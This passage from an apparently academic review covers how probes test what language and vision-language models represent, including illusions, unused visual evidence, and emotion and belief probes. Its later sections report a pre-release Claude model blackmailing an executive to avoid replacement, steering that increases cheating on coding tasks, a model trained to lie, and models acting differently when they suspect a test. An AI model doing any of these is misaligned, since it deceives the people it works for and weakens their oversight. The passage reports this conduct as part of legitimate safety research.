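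The false claim at rung −1 is better evidence that the inducers mattered. When Watanabe told the models that the line the illusion makes look shorter was slightly longer, 81 to 87 percent of the answers that named a side still matched the illusion. On control images, Sonnet usually agreed with this kind of false claim and named the other side only 16 percent of the time. Haiku with thinking off tended to contradict the claim even on control images, so its answers on the illusions are weaker evidence.

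### Illusions on the control images

The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether lines look parallel or whether a pattern seems to move. D doesn't apply to these, so Watanabe compared the illusions with their controls:

$$\Delta = p(\text{illusion answer} \mid \text{normal or reversed}) - p(\text{illusion answer} \mid \text{control})$$

A model that answers "yes, it moves" to every version of a pattern gets a Δ of 0. Watanabe called an illusion's effect stimulus-driven if the 95 percent interval for Δ was above 0, or if the interval for D was above 0.5 and at least 10 percent of the answers named a side.

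The Hering figure, whose straight lines look bowed, passed this test easily, with a Δ of 0.89 for Sonnet at rung 6 with thinking on. The Ouchi pattern, whose centre seems to drift against its surroundings, failed. The models reported movement as often in the control image, which doesn't produce the effect, as in the illusion. The Fraser spiral, which is made of separate circles but looks like a spiral, and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, which seem to turn, failed in the same way. For these three figures, the models gave the illusion answer on the control images at least 94 percent of the time in every setting. For the Kanizsa figure, in which notched discs normally suggest a triangle, the models also reported a triangle in at least 90 percent of answers about the control.

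The two models answered differently on a fifth figure, the "rotating snakes". Both answered that its control was rotating, although people don't see it move. But with thinking on, Sonnet almost always gave the direction of rotation that people would see in the normal and reversed versions (D = 0.99 at rung 0), while Haiku gave one direction regardless of the image.

Recall is the better explanation for these figures. In a check before the main experiment, the illusion's name and "typical" answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models replied. Ullman's finding therefore still holds for some illusions in models released almost two years later, but not for most size comparisons. On the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf controls, the models correctly answered "same" almost every time.

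### An illusion the models could not name

Another way to reduce the role of memory is to use an obscure illusion. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a picture with a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. The line would hit the top dot if extended, but 131 people judged that it would hit lower, at position 4.65 on average, counting the top dot as 1. Four models failed to name the illusion in 80 attempts. Five models all judged that the line would hit too low, as people do. Three of those five were either in the naming test or smaller versions of models that were.

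This looks like good evidence against recall, but the top dot is a poor choice of correct answer because errors can only go downward. On the researchers' scale from 0 (correct) to 10, a model that always chose the middle dot would score 5, and three of the five models scored between 4.91 and 5.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three, chose the 4.30th dot on average when counting from the top and the 3.97th when counting from the bottom. Those are different places in the column, so it may have been biased toward certain numbers. GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash consistently chose dots below the middle, which is harder to explain by guessing. Testing a reversed figure, with the line sloping down to the bottom dot, would help to distinguish such a bias from an illusion.

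Watanabe and colleagues also tried to correct Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose average answer was dot 5.45. Naming the illusion or telling the model to ignore prior knowledge made little difference. When they told it the correct answer and asked for its own visual estimate, its average moved to 1.35. In the ladder results, by contrast, illusion answers persisted after the truth was stated, and people usually continue to see illusions like these even when they know the truth. Qwen may simply have repeated the answer it was given.

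### Appearance or learned description

Watanabe offers two explanations for why the models answer differently when asked what is true of a figure and how it looks. The models may have something like a human illusion, which persists even when the viewer knows the truth, or they may have learned how people describe such figures. He writes, "Our data cannot tell these apart."

The new drawings and the measure D rule out only the simplest kind of recall, in which a model repeats a fixed answer about a familiar picture. A model could instead have learned the rule that a line with reversed arrowheads looks longer to people than one with ordinary arrowheads. It would identify the arrowheads in the image and apply the rule, so its answers would switch sides when the figure was reversed. It would answer that the lines are equal when asked about their actual lengths, pick the line with reversed arrowheads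 when asked which looks longer, and keep that second answer after being told the truth or a false claim. A model with a persisting appearance should give the same results. The model that applies the rule does perceive the arrowheads, but it need not have any state that presents one line as longer.

The effect of thinking gives some support to the idea of a learned rule, since applying a rule might well take some reasoning. People see the Müller-Lyer illusion at a glance, but Haiku's answers followed the arrowheads only with thinking on, when D rose from 0.47 to 0.84 at rung 0. However, thinking also helped Haiku detect real differences, so Haiku may just have needed more time to compare the lines. Sonnet's D for this figure was also 1.00 even with thinking off.

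Watanabe and colleagues suggest a possibility between these explanations, in which a model trained on many human descriptions of images picks up general tendencies of human vision and applies them to figures it has never seen. If this learning gave the model an internal state that presented one line as longer, and later processing used that state, the model would have an appearance learned from people's words. It would have no such state if it had learned only what people say.

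A good belief probe could read everything the model represents about the lines if the model has only learned the rule, but it could miss the illusory appearance if the model still represents that too. The model's answers could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from its activations.

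## Visual information that a model encodes but does not report

Several recent studies have looked for a different kind of mismatch in vision-language models, where the model answers wrongly even though its activations seem to contain the right answer. For example, a model shown a picture of an ostrich edited to have three legs may answer that the ostrich has two, while a probe on the model's activations predicts three.

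### The path from image to answer

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. A projection, usually a small network, converts each list to the length that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model takes the converted lists as visual tokens, placed before the words of the question, and processes them through its layers.

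*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that putting the picture before the question matters for probing, because the visual tokens then can't depend on the question. A probe on a visual token therefore reads what the model has extracted from the picture alone, while a probe at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, reads what has reached that point from both the picture and the question.

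Researchers can place a probe after the encoder, after the projection, or at any layer and position in the language model. If accuracy is high at one stage and low at the next, the model has either lost the information or changed it into a form that the probe can't read. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so the results come from open models, which are mostly small and often a generation or more behind the best commercial ones.

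### Where accuracy falls

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign of the mismatch. Four leading models of the time averaged 58 percent on seven simple tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap. Two small open models did worse, but linear probes on their encoders' output solved the circle task and a task about crossing lines with at least 99.47 percent accuracy.

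Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared the stages directly. They averaged the activations at each stage into a single list per image and trained a linear probe on it. They also trained probes on shuffled labels as a control task. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023:

| Task | Guessing | Probe after encoder | Probe after projection | Probe at output | Model's answer |
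|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 6.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 6.6% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 6.6% | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds and bird species, nearly all the loss happens inside the language model. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the model had little training in connecting these visual details with names, since only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. A larger language model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In LLaVA-NEXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31 to 49 percent when the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, while the probe's accuracy after the projection stayed at about 87 percent.

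The comparison favours the probe, because the probe trains on labelled photographs of the same breeds used in the test. It learns from the labels which pattern of activations corresponds to "beagle", while the model must have learned this beforehand. A model that fails the test may encode how a beagle looks without encoding that the dog is a beagle. If so, the probe can still supply the name from its training labels, so its success doesn't show that the model encoded the breed but failed to report it.

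### A count that disappears before the answer

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by asking for counts and probing the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Any count they found there had already moved from the picture to that position. They used pictures of familiar things edited to change the number of parts, like the three-legged ostrich, so that the true count differed from what a language prior would suggest.

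The researchers trained a small network, or probe, at every layer of two Qwen2.5-VL models to assign a probability to each count from one to nine. They then examined the errors in which the model had answered with the familiar count. An error qualified if the probe at some intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50 percent before the familiar count became persistently dominant. That layer's probe also had to be over 90 percent accurate on held-out examples. In the 3-billion-parameter model, 49.8 percent of these errors qualified, compared with 62.5 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model.

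These figures may be somewhat too high. An error qualifies if any one of several layers meets the standard, so a probe has several chances to be right by luck. The probes were also more flexible than linear ones, so they may have done some of the counting themselves.

To find out whether the readable count affects the answer, Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures. The smaller Qwen model answered 138 of the normal pictures correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. For each pair and each layer, they calculated

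$$u = s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{normal}}, \qquad M = t_{\text{edited}} - t_{\text{normal}}$$

Here s is the probe's score for the true count minus its score for the familiar one, and t is the same difference in the model's own output. u measures how far the edit moves the probe's score towards the new count, and M measures how far it moves the model's output. If the model relies on what the probe reads, pairs with a large u should also have a large M. When u was one standard deviation higher, M was only 0.12 higher in layers 12 to 23, compared with 0.88 higher in layers 24 to 35. The larger Qwen model and a LLaVA model showed a similar rise in the later layers.

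Zhou and colleagues then tested cause and effect in the smaller model. They ran it on the normal picture but, at one layer, replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with the one from the edited picture. Replacements at middle layers barely changed the output. Replacing the activation just before layer 27 moved t by 0.067 towards the edited count, and replacing it just after layer 27 moved t by 0.223. At the final layer the shift was 0.301, which must be the whole average effect of the edit, because that activation alone determines the next token. A shift of that size multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only about 1.35, which helps explain why the model's answer rarely changed.

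Nearly all of the jump at layer 27 came from its attention step, which moves information between positions, so the information that shifted the answer probably came from other positions in the prompt at that layer. The count that probes could read at the end of the prompt several layers earlier seems to have contributed little. This isn't conclusive, because the replacement left the normal picture's visual tokens in place, and later layers could have used them to overwrite the imported count.

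### How many errors leave evidence unused

Veikherman and colleagues tried to estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary photographs. They asked two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of an object, using about 6,000 images.

Veikherman and colleagues built a probe, VELens, that applies the model's output layer, which normally ranks possible next words, to the visual tokens at every layer. For a yellow car, they took the tokens inside the car's outline and calculated the share of competing colour words that ranked below "yellow". A logistic regression then combined the scores from all layers into one prediction. A second probe tested whether the model had encoded a car in that part of the image. Evidence counted as encoded only if both probes gave a positive result. With the best pair of probes, the AUROC was 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

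When the models answered wrongly, the probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4 percent of cases for LLaVA and 70.0 percent for Qwen. Probes can produce false positives and false negatives, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the true share.

Write μ for the true share of errors in which the evidence is encoded, and n for the share in which the probe finds nothing. The probe finds nothing at a rate m when the evidence is present and at a rate r when it is missing. Then

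$$n = m\mu + r(1-\mu) \ge r(1-\mu), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{n}{r}$$

Nobody can measure r directly, because that would require knowing which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues therefore added noise to the object in each picture, at a strength that left it recognisable, and measured how often the probe then found nothing. They assumed that r is at least this high. For LLaVA, n is 0.156, and the reported lower bound of 77.5 percent implies that the probe found nothing in about 69 percent of the noisy pictures:

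$$1 - \frac{0.156}{0.69} \approx 0.77$$

For Qwen, n is 0.30, the implied rate is about 77 percent, and the lower bound is 61.0 percent. A similar calculation, using pictures in which everything except the object is blurred, gives an upper bound. The blurring hardly improved detection, so the upper bound rules out very little.

The lower bound depends on the assumption about r, which could be wrong. Suppose a model has not encoded a banana's colour, but the probe responds to "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow. Noise might also hide the fact that the object is a banana, which would remove this clue. The probe would then more often find nothing in noisy pictures than in clean pictures whose colour the model has not encoded, and the bound would be too high. For LLaVA, the conclusion that most errors leave evidence unused would hold even if r were much lower than assumed, as long as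 it stayed above 0.31. For Qwen, r has to be above 0.60.

Veikherman and colleagues also tried to make the models use the evidence. At every layer, they increased the attention from the prompt's words to the object's part of the picture. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12 percent of the other errors, but it also made just under 5 percent of the right answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with evidence suggests that the probes detect something the models can use. Still, about three quarters of those errors remained, even with more attention directed to the object.

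### Arrows and blurred pictures

Two other studies report a similar gap on weaker evidence. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows. The model gave the colour of an arrow correctly 80.6 percent of the time, but it was close to the chance level of 50 percent on which way an arrow pointed (53.9 percent) and on whether a path of several arrows joined two shapes (55.9 percent).

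Yoshida and colleagues trained linear probes throughout the encoder and the language model. Early probes had detected whatever colour was in their patch without identifying the right shape, so the researchers added diagrams in which the target was missing. They report that arrow direction and connecting paths were decodable, meaning only that accuracy was better than chance, and they often took the best result from many positions. With 200 test diagrams, the best of 100 independent probes guessing at random would average about 59 percent accuracy. In the encoder, accuracy for arrow properties stayed close to the threshold. For paths, probes at the question's words were slightly above chance across many layers, which is somewhat harder to explain by luck.

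The researchers also replaced the activations at the most informative positions with an average activation that carried no information about the particular diagram. This lowered accuracy on node shape by up to 55.7 points compared with replacing the same number of random positions, so the model uses that information. The test couldn't work for arrow direction or paths because the model's accuracy on them was already near chance. Strengthening the signal and checking whether the answers improve would be a better test.

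Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about. On 83 examples where blurring had barely changed one model's output, linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished the blurred pictures from the clean ones 72 to 79 percent of the time. The models' preferred answer changed in only 2 to 11 percent of cases.

Zhang attributes this to a break between the encoder and the language model, but the probes detected blur, and the questions weren't about blur. Someone asked whether a photograph contains a dog can notice that the dog is blurred and still correctly answer yes. The answers also changed little partly because Zhang chose the examples for their insensitivity. This most affects the model Zhang used to choose them, although the other five changed their answers in only 6 to 11 percent of cases. The results show that the encoders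 registered the blur, but not that any correct answer went unused.

### When the information may be missing

Unused evidence doesn't explain every error. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the evidence was missing in 15.6 percent of LLaVA's errors and 30.0 percent of Qwen's, though their lower bounds allow for as much as 22.5 and 39.0 percent. In the counting experiments, the true count did not meet the standard for being decodable in about half of the smaller Qwen model's prior-following errors. In these cases the model may not have encoded the count, or the probe may not have found it.

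The most striking evidence of a deficient encoder is in the last row of the table from Chandhok and colleagues. Across all the models they tested, their probes identified whether one object was above, below, left or right of another only about half the time. They conclude that the encoders are at fault.

However, LLaVA-1.5 itself answered 63 percent of these questions correctly, and its 13-billion-parameter version answered 74 percent. A language model without the picture scored 25.6 percent, about chance, so the extra accuracy must come from the image. The language model receives information about the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain more about position than the probe detected. Chandhok and colleagues had averaged all the patches together before probing, which likely discarded much of this information. The low score is probably due more to the probe than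 to the encoder, but nobody would have noticed this if the model had also answered at chance.

Pictures described in text provide a clearer case of missing visual content. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line and asked how many of each shape it draws. Models trained to process images did no better than the text-only models they were built from, although the image-trained models did far better when shown the finished drawing. Probes on the image-trained models' activations also recovered no more visual structure than probes on the text-only models. Learning to process images therefore did not lead these models to visualise what they read.

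### Is an unused signal a representation?

The true count in the edited pictures probably meets the information condition, and so do the colours and materials in the photographs. The direction of an arrow barely meets it. The probes on blurred pictures show that the model encodes information about blur, which is not the property the question was about.

The use condition is harder to apply because "unused" can mean unused on one occasion or never used at all. A fuel gauge still represents the level of petrol when the driver forgets to look at it, because she relies on it on other journeys. If a stain on the dashboard happened to shrink as the tank emptied, it would carry the same information, but it wouldn't represent the petrol if nobody ever relied on it. So it seems best to ask whether the model uses a kind of state across many pictures. Requiring it to use the state every time would mean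 that a model could never overlook something it represents, although people clearly do.

On this reading, many of the colour signals in photographs probably count as representations. The models answer most of these questions correctly, and increasing their attention to the object corrects some errors. It remains to be shown that the state a model uses when it is right is the same one that the probe finds when it is wrong. To check this, a researcher could find a direction for "yellow" using only pictures that the model describes correctly, then test whether strengthening it corrects errors on other pictures.

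There is weaker evidence that the model uses the leg count that probes can read at the middle layers. Replacing that count hardly affected the output, and the information that did matter seems to have arrived later from elsewhere. The model may well represent the number of legs in its visual tokens, and the copy that the probes read at the end of the prompt may be a by-product.

If these signals are representations, a belief probe might miss them too. If it returned a number near 0 for "this ostrich has three legs", it would miss the model's correct representation of the legs, much as it misses how the Müller-Lyer lines look. If it returned a number near 1, it would have detected a belief that the model's answer doesn't express. Zhou and colleagues' probes can't distinguish these cases, because they detect a number of legs but not whether the model takes that number to be true.

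### Looking for an illusion inside a model

When we know we are looking at an illusion, we judge correctly even though our perception is wrong. The ostrich case is close to the reverse, because the model has a correct perceptual signal but gives a wrong answer when its language prior overrides that signal. In both cases, a perceptual state disagrees with the final judgment, so the ostrich case makes it more plausible that a network could contain such a state. It doesn't make it more likely that the network's perceptual state would be wrong in the way that ours is in an illusion.

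The probes in these experiments tested for facts about the picture, such as its true colours and counts, not for misleading appearances. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* looks for illusory content inside networks, but a network that only removes noise produces no separate judgement that the lines are equal. Showing that an appearance persists despite a correct judgement would require finding both in the same model.

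Researchers could adapt the methods for counts to look for such an appearance. They could train a probe to compare the lengths of plain lines, then apply it to the Müller-Lyer figure after the model has learned that the figure's lines are equal. If the probe classified the line with reversed arrowheads as longer, and chose the other line when the arrowheads were swapped, it might have detected the appearance behind the answers that Watanabe collected.

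But the illusion could also come from the probe. Reversed arrowheads make the whole figure wider, and a probe trained only on plain lines might measure the width of the figure instead of the length of the line. A probe trained on figures with arrowheads, labelled with the true line lengths, would learn to correct for the arrowheads and might then output equal lengths even if the model represented the lines as unequal.

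To help separate these possibilities, the researcher could take the activation that the probe reads from one version of the figure and put it into the model's run on the reversed version. If the model then changed its answer about which line looks longer but still answered that the lines were equal in length, it would be using that state only for how the lines look. The state might still encode only a learned description of what people see, so she would also want to test whether it affected tasks that never mention appearance, such as choosing where to cut the line in half.

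## How probes for appearances, goals, emotions and other states are validated

Researchers label the training data for a truth probe using known facts, but they have no such facts about a network's goals, its emotions or how a line looks to it. They have to take the labels for these states from other sources, such as a story, an instruction or the network's own choices. The source determines which other states a probe could detect instead of the intended one.

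Truth labels for simple facts rarely differ from what the network believes, but it is often unclear whether a label for an emotion or a goal matches the network's own state. The label must also specify both the network's attitude and the content, so a probe for supposition should respond differently when the network supposes a proposition than when it believes the same proposition.

### Beliefs that a model attributes to others

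Labels are easiest to obtain for the beliefs of fictional characters, because whoever writes the story decides what each character knows. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The model reads the story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains:

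| Version | Statement | True in the story | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

A probe meant to detect Noor's belief might instead detect whether the statement is true. Such a probe would be right about her belief in two of the four rows, which is no better than guessing. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, many attention heads encoded whether the statement was true. Most predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers did so with over 80 percent accuracy.

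Zhu and colleagues then pushed the heads' activations along several directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed:

| Push towards | Right when character saw the change | Right when character missed it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| A random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
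| "This is false" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

A probe could read the character's belief from a direction in the model's activations, but pushing the activations along that direction had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal for the truth outweighed the change. Only pushing along a direction that contrasted the character's belief with the truth had a large effect.

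The last column is worth checking in any experiment of this kind. On a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the same kind of push raised accuracy from 47 to 74 percent when the character had missed the change, but lowered it from 73 to 63 percent when the character had seen it. The share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent. The push seems to have made the model favour one kind of answer without making it better at working out what the character knew.

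*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its video labels from a simulated grid of rooms. If an agent closes a door, the simulator records that the agent can't see what happens on the other side. Filmed scenes don't show what a person has noticed, since someone may face a plate without noticing it. But the labels count an example as wrong if either the viewpoint or the inference is wrong, so a good score doesn't establish whether an attention head detects the viewpoint or the inference.

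In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for where a model separates a character's belief from the facts. They used prompts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by a question about Anna or the cup. They searched for small sets of directions that changed the answer when copied from one run of the model into another.

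One such set stores the colour. Steele and colleagues located it using questions about Anna, but changing it also changed answers about reality, with 87 to 95 percent of its usual effect, so it does not control whose view the model reports. A different set, at the last token of the question, selects between Anna's colour and the real one. Copying this set from a prompt about another object in another colour made the model switch to the other colour in its own prompt, never to the colour in the prompt it was copied from.

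Selecting belief and selecting reality also involved different directions. Steele and colleagues required the wrong selector to have less than 0.30 of the right selector's effect. The largest ratio was 0.28, for a Qwen model, but they had not set this limit before testing Qwen, only before testing the other model families. The stronger evidence is therefore from Mistral and OLMo-2, where the ratios were 0.01 or less. When they removed the selectors during ordinary runs of OLMo-2, accuracy about Anna's belief fell from 96 percent to 0, and accuracy about reality fell from 100 percent to 2. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

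A probe alone would have been misleading. In one Qwen model, a linear probe at the colour word perfectly classified whether the colour was part of Anna's belief or of reality, but the directions that controlled the answer from that position did not distinguish between the two.

Attributed beliefs do little to challenge the completeness of belief probes, since someone can probe the statement "Anna believes the cup is blue". They are more useful as a model for testing appearances, because what Anna thinks can differ from what is true, much as how something looks can differ from how it is.

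### Emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took their emotion labels from fiction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". To get an "emotion vector" for each word, they averaged the model's activations over the matching stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed the directions along which its activations varied most in unemotional text.

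The labels describe what a character feels, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. They found that the vectors don't always track the speaker's emotion. In one test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose changes from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in later layers, although the user is just as cheerful. The vectors seem to encode whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. They work in much the same way for the user, the AI assistant and invented characters.

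To look for a more lasting emotional state, Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe on dialogues in which a speaker showed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Any probe whose labels come from scripted scenarios could fail in the same way, and testing it on held-out scripts won't detect the problem.

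The paper's best evidence that the model uses the emotion vectors comes from a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 percent of the activations' usual size raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66 percent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to 0.

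The "desperate" vector probably represents more than unpleasantness, since adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. But positive or negative sentiment is still a serious alternative explanation for what emotion probes in general detect. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found that scores on eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models were enough to sort tweets into positive and negative with 89 and 91 percent accuracy.

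Khan and colleagues then tested whether removing the emotion directions made the models worse at classifying sentiment. Because removing any direction can do some damage, they compared this with removing random directions, adjusting the strength so that both changed the activations by about the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They conclude that the results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. The models were much smaller and the task much simpler than in the blackmail experiment, so the result doesn't contradict that experiment, but the same matched comparison with random directions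 would be a useful addition to it.

A large push along a direction can also change the output without confirming what the direction represents. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three raters who didn't know how each text had been produced all agreed that pushing along a joy-anger direction changed the emotional tone as intended. It also reports that the pushes towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. This is weaker evidence for a representation of anger than coherent angry text would be.

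Several studies have compared the arrangement of emotion vectors with people's ratings of emotions. The main dimension of Claude's emotion vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlates with human ratings at 0.81. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma-2-27B, which was not trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller open models.

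Part of this agreement comes from the words themselves. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's initial lists of numbers for each token, before any layer had processed them. The match for arousal, or how intense an emotion is, depended more on processing. It rose from 0.18 in the initial lists to 0.67 about two thirds of the way through the model, but Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated because it held only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions.

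A belief probe could capture some of this information by returning a high number for "the character in this story is desperate". It is harder to find a statement that describes the state that changed Claude's behaviour. In coding tasks that Claude could not complete honestly, moving the "desperate" vector from strongly suppressed to strongly boosted raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 percent. In one example, the model's text showed no sign of desperation. The vector may be a representation that guides behaviour without being a belief that anybody is desperate.

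### Goals and preferences

When a researcher labels a model's goal, the model's choices are better evidence than the instruction in its prompt or the behaviour that its training rewarded. A model can represent an instruction without adopting it, and training can produce a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

To study Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked it to choose between every pair in both orders, which gave 4,032 choices. They converted these into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector as Claude read the activity, and −0.74 with that of the "hostile" vector.

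Next, they pushed along an emotion vector at the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" push raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" push lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale,

$$P(\text{chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

where Δ is the activity's score minus the other activity's score. If Claude had been equally likely to choose either, a gain of 212 would raise the chance to about 77 percent, and a loss of 303 would lower it to about 15 percent.

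The vectors clearly affect which activity Claude says it prefers, but they might do so by changing what Claude takes the activities to be like. Steering might make formatting a spreadsheet seem more enjoyable, for example, so Claude would choose differently even though its preference for enjoyable things hadn't changed. Answering "A" or "B" is also a weaker sign of preference than giving something up to get A.

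A researcher can test whether a probe has found a goal or a habit by changing what the model believes. Friedman and Duede describe one account on which a system that desires something tends to act in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Suppose a probe reports that a model wants to get a file to a colleague, and the model usually sends files by email. If we convince the model that email is down, it should switch to another method. If it keeps trying to send emails, the probe may have found only a tendency to send emails. Pushing against the goal direction should make the model less likely to use either method.

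Another account in Friedman and Duede lists eight signs of desire, including taking pleasure in the thing desired, noticing information about it and believing it to be good. On this account, a system has a desire if it shows enough of these signs, so no single intervention would settle whether it has one.

Intentions involve more than desires. Friedman and Duede discuss Williams's work on function vectors. To extract one, researchers show a model a few examples of a task, such as replacing words with their opposites, and average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most. Adding the vector to another prompt can make the model carry out the same task. The labels are easy to obtain because they are the tasks in the examples.

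Williams argues that function vectors have some but not all features of intentions. For example, their content is abstract enough to be satisfied in many ways. But an intention also involves commitment, so it should survive distractions, fit with the system's other intentions and resist reconsideration. To test for this, a researcher could interrupt the task and check whether the vector stays active and brings the model back to the task. If the vector disappears as soon as the examples stop being relevant, it probably represents the pattern in the prompt rather than something the model intends to do.

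### Deception and awareness of being tested

A model deceives someone if it asserts a statement it represents as false in order to make them believe it. To label deception fully, researchers would therefore have to read both the model's beliefs and its goals. It is much easier to instruct or train a model to give false answers and label those answers as lies, as Jayabahu did in the game with allies and rivals.

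The true value was known in that game, but the game would be a poor source of labels for a lie probe. The reward-trained Gemma model lied on every rival trial, so if it was always honest with allies, a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the word "rival". The researcher would need some trials in which the model tells a rival the truth and others in which it lies to an ally. Trials with honest mistakes and openly fictional answers would help rule out probes that detect only falsehood.

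Even then, the probe might detect the instruction to lie instead of the act of lying. Intervening on the probe's direction could help tell these apart. If the direction represents an aim to mislead, pushing against it should make the model tell the truth when it knows the answer, without making it worse at answering or at writing fiction. Intervening on Jayabahu's most accurate truth direction did almost nothing to make the reward-trained Gemma more truthful. Whatever made the model lie may be separate from its representation of the truth, in which case a deception probe would have to detect the cause of the lying.

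A researcher studying test awareness can label each conversation as a test or real use. But these labels record whether the model was being tested, and a model may fail to notice a test or wrongly suspect one. Tests also tend to differ from real use in other ways, such as having tidier documents and more dramatic stakes. A probe could learn those differences even if the model drew no conclusion from them.

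Pairs of conversations with matching style and stakes would be a better check of the probe. The researcher could also steer the model's activations against the probe's direction during a test. If the direction represents test awareness, the model should behave more as it does in real use. If the model becomes reckless in every setting, the direction may represent caution.

Test awareness can also interfere with experiments on other states. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail scenario because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never committed blackmail. Their percentages therefore don't apply to the model that Anthropic released. Pushing towards "desperate" may also have raised the blackmail rate partly by making the early version treat the scenario as real. Measuring test awareness during the same runs would help to check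 this.

The table compares the labels, interventions and rivals for each kind of state, and adds appearances:

| State | Source of labels | Intervention that would support the reading | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another's belief | What a character saw | Answers about the character change, but not answers about the facts | The truth, or a colour or object stored for either question |
| Emotion | Stories or texts about an emotion | Behaviour changes as that emotion would predict, and more than with other pushes of equal size | Sentiment, or another character's emotion |
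| Goal or preference | Choices | The model stops pursuing the outcome by any method | A habit, an instruction, or a belief that the option is good |
| Deception | Instructed or rewarded lies | The model tells the truth but keeps its other abilities | The listener's role, fiction, or an honest mistake |
| Test awareness | Tests and real conversations | Behaviour in tests becomes more like behaviour in real use | Artificial style, or general caution |
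| Appearance | Real differences in length | Answers about looks change, but not answers about fact | A judgement, or a learned description of what people see |

### A two-way test for appearances

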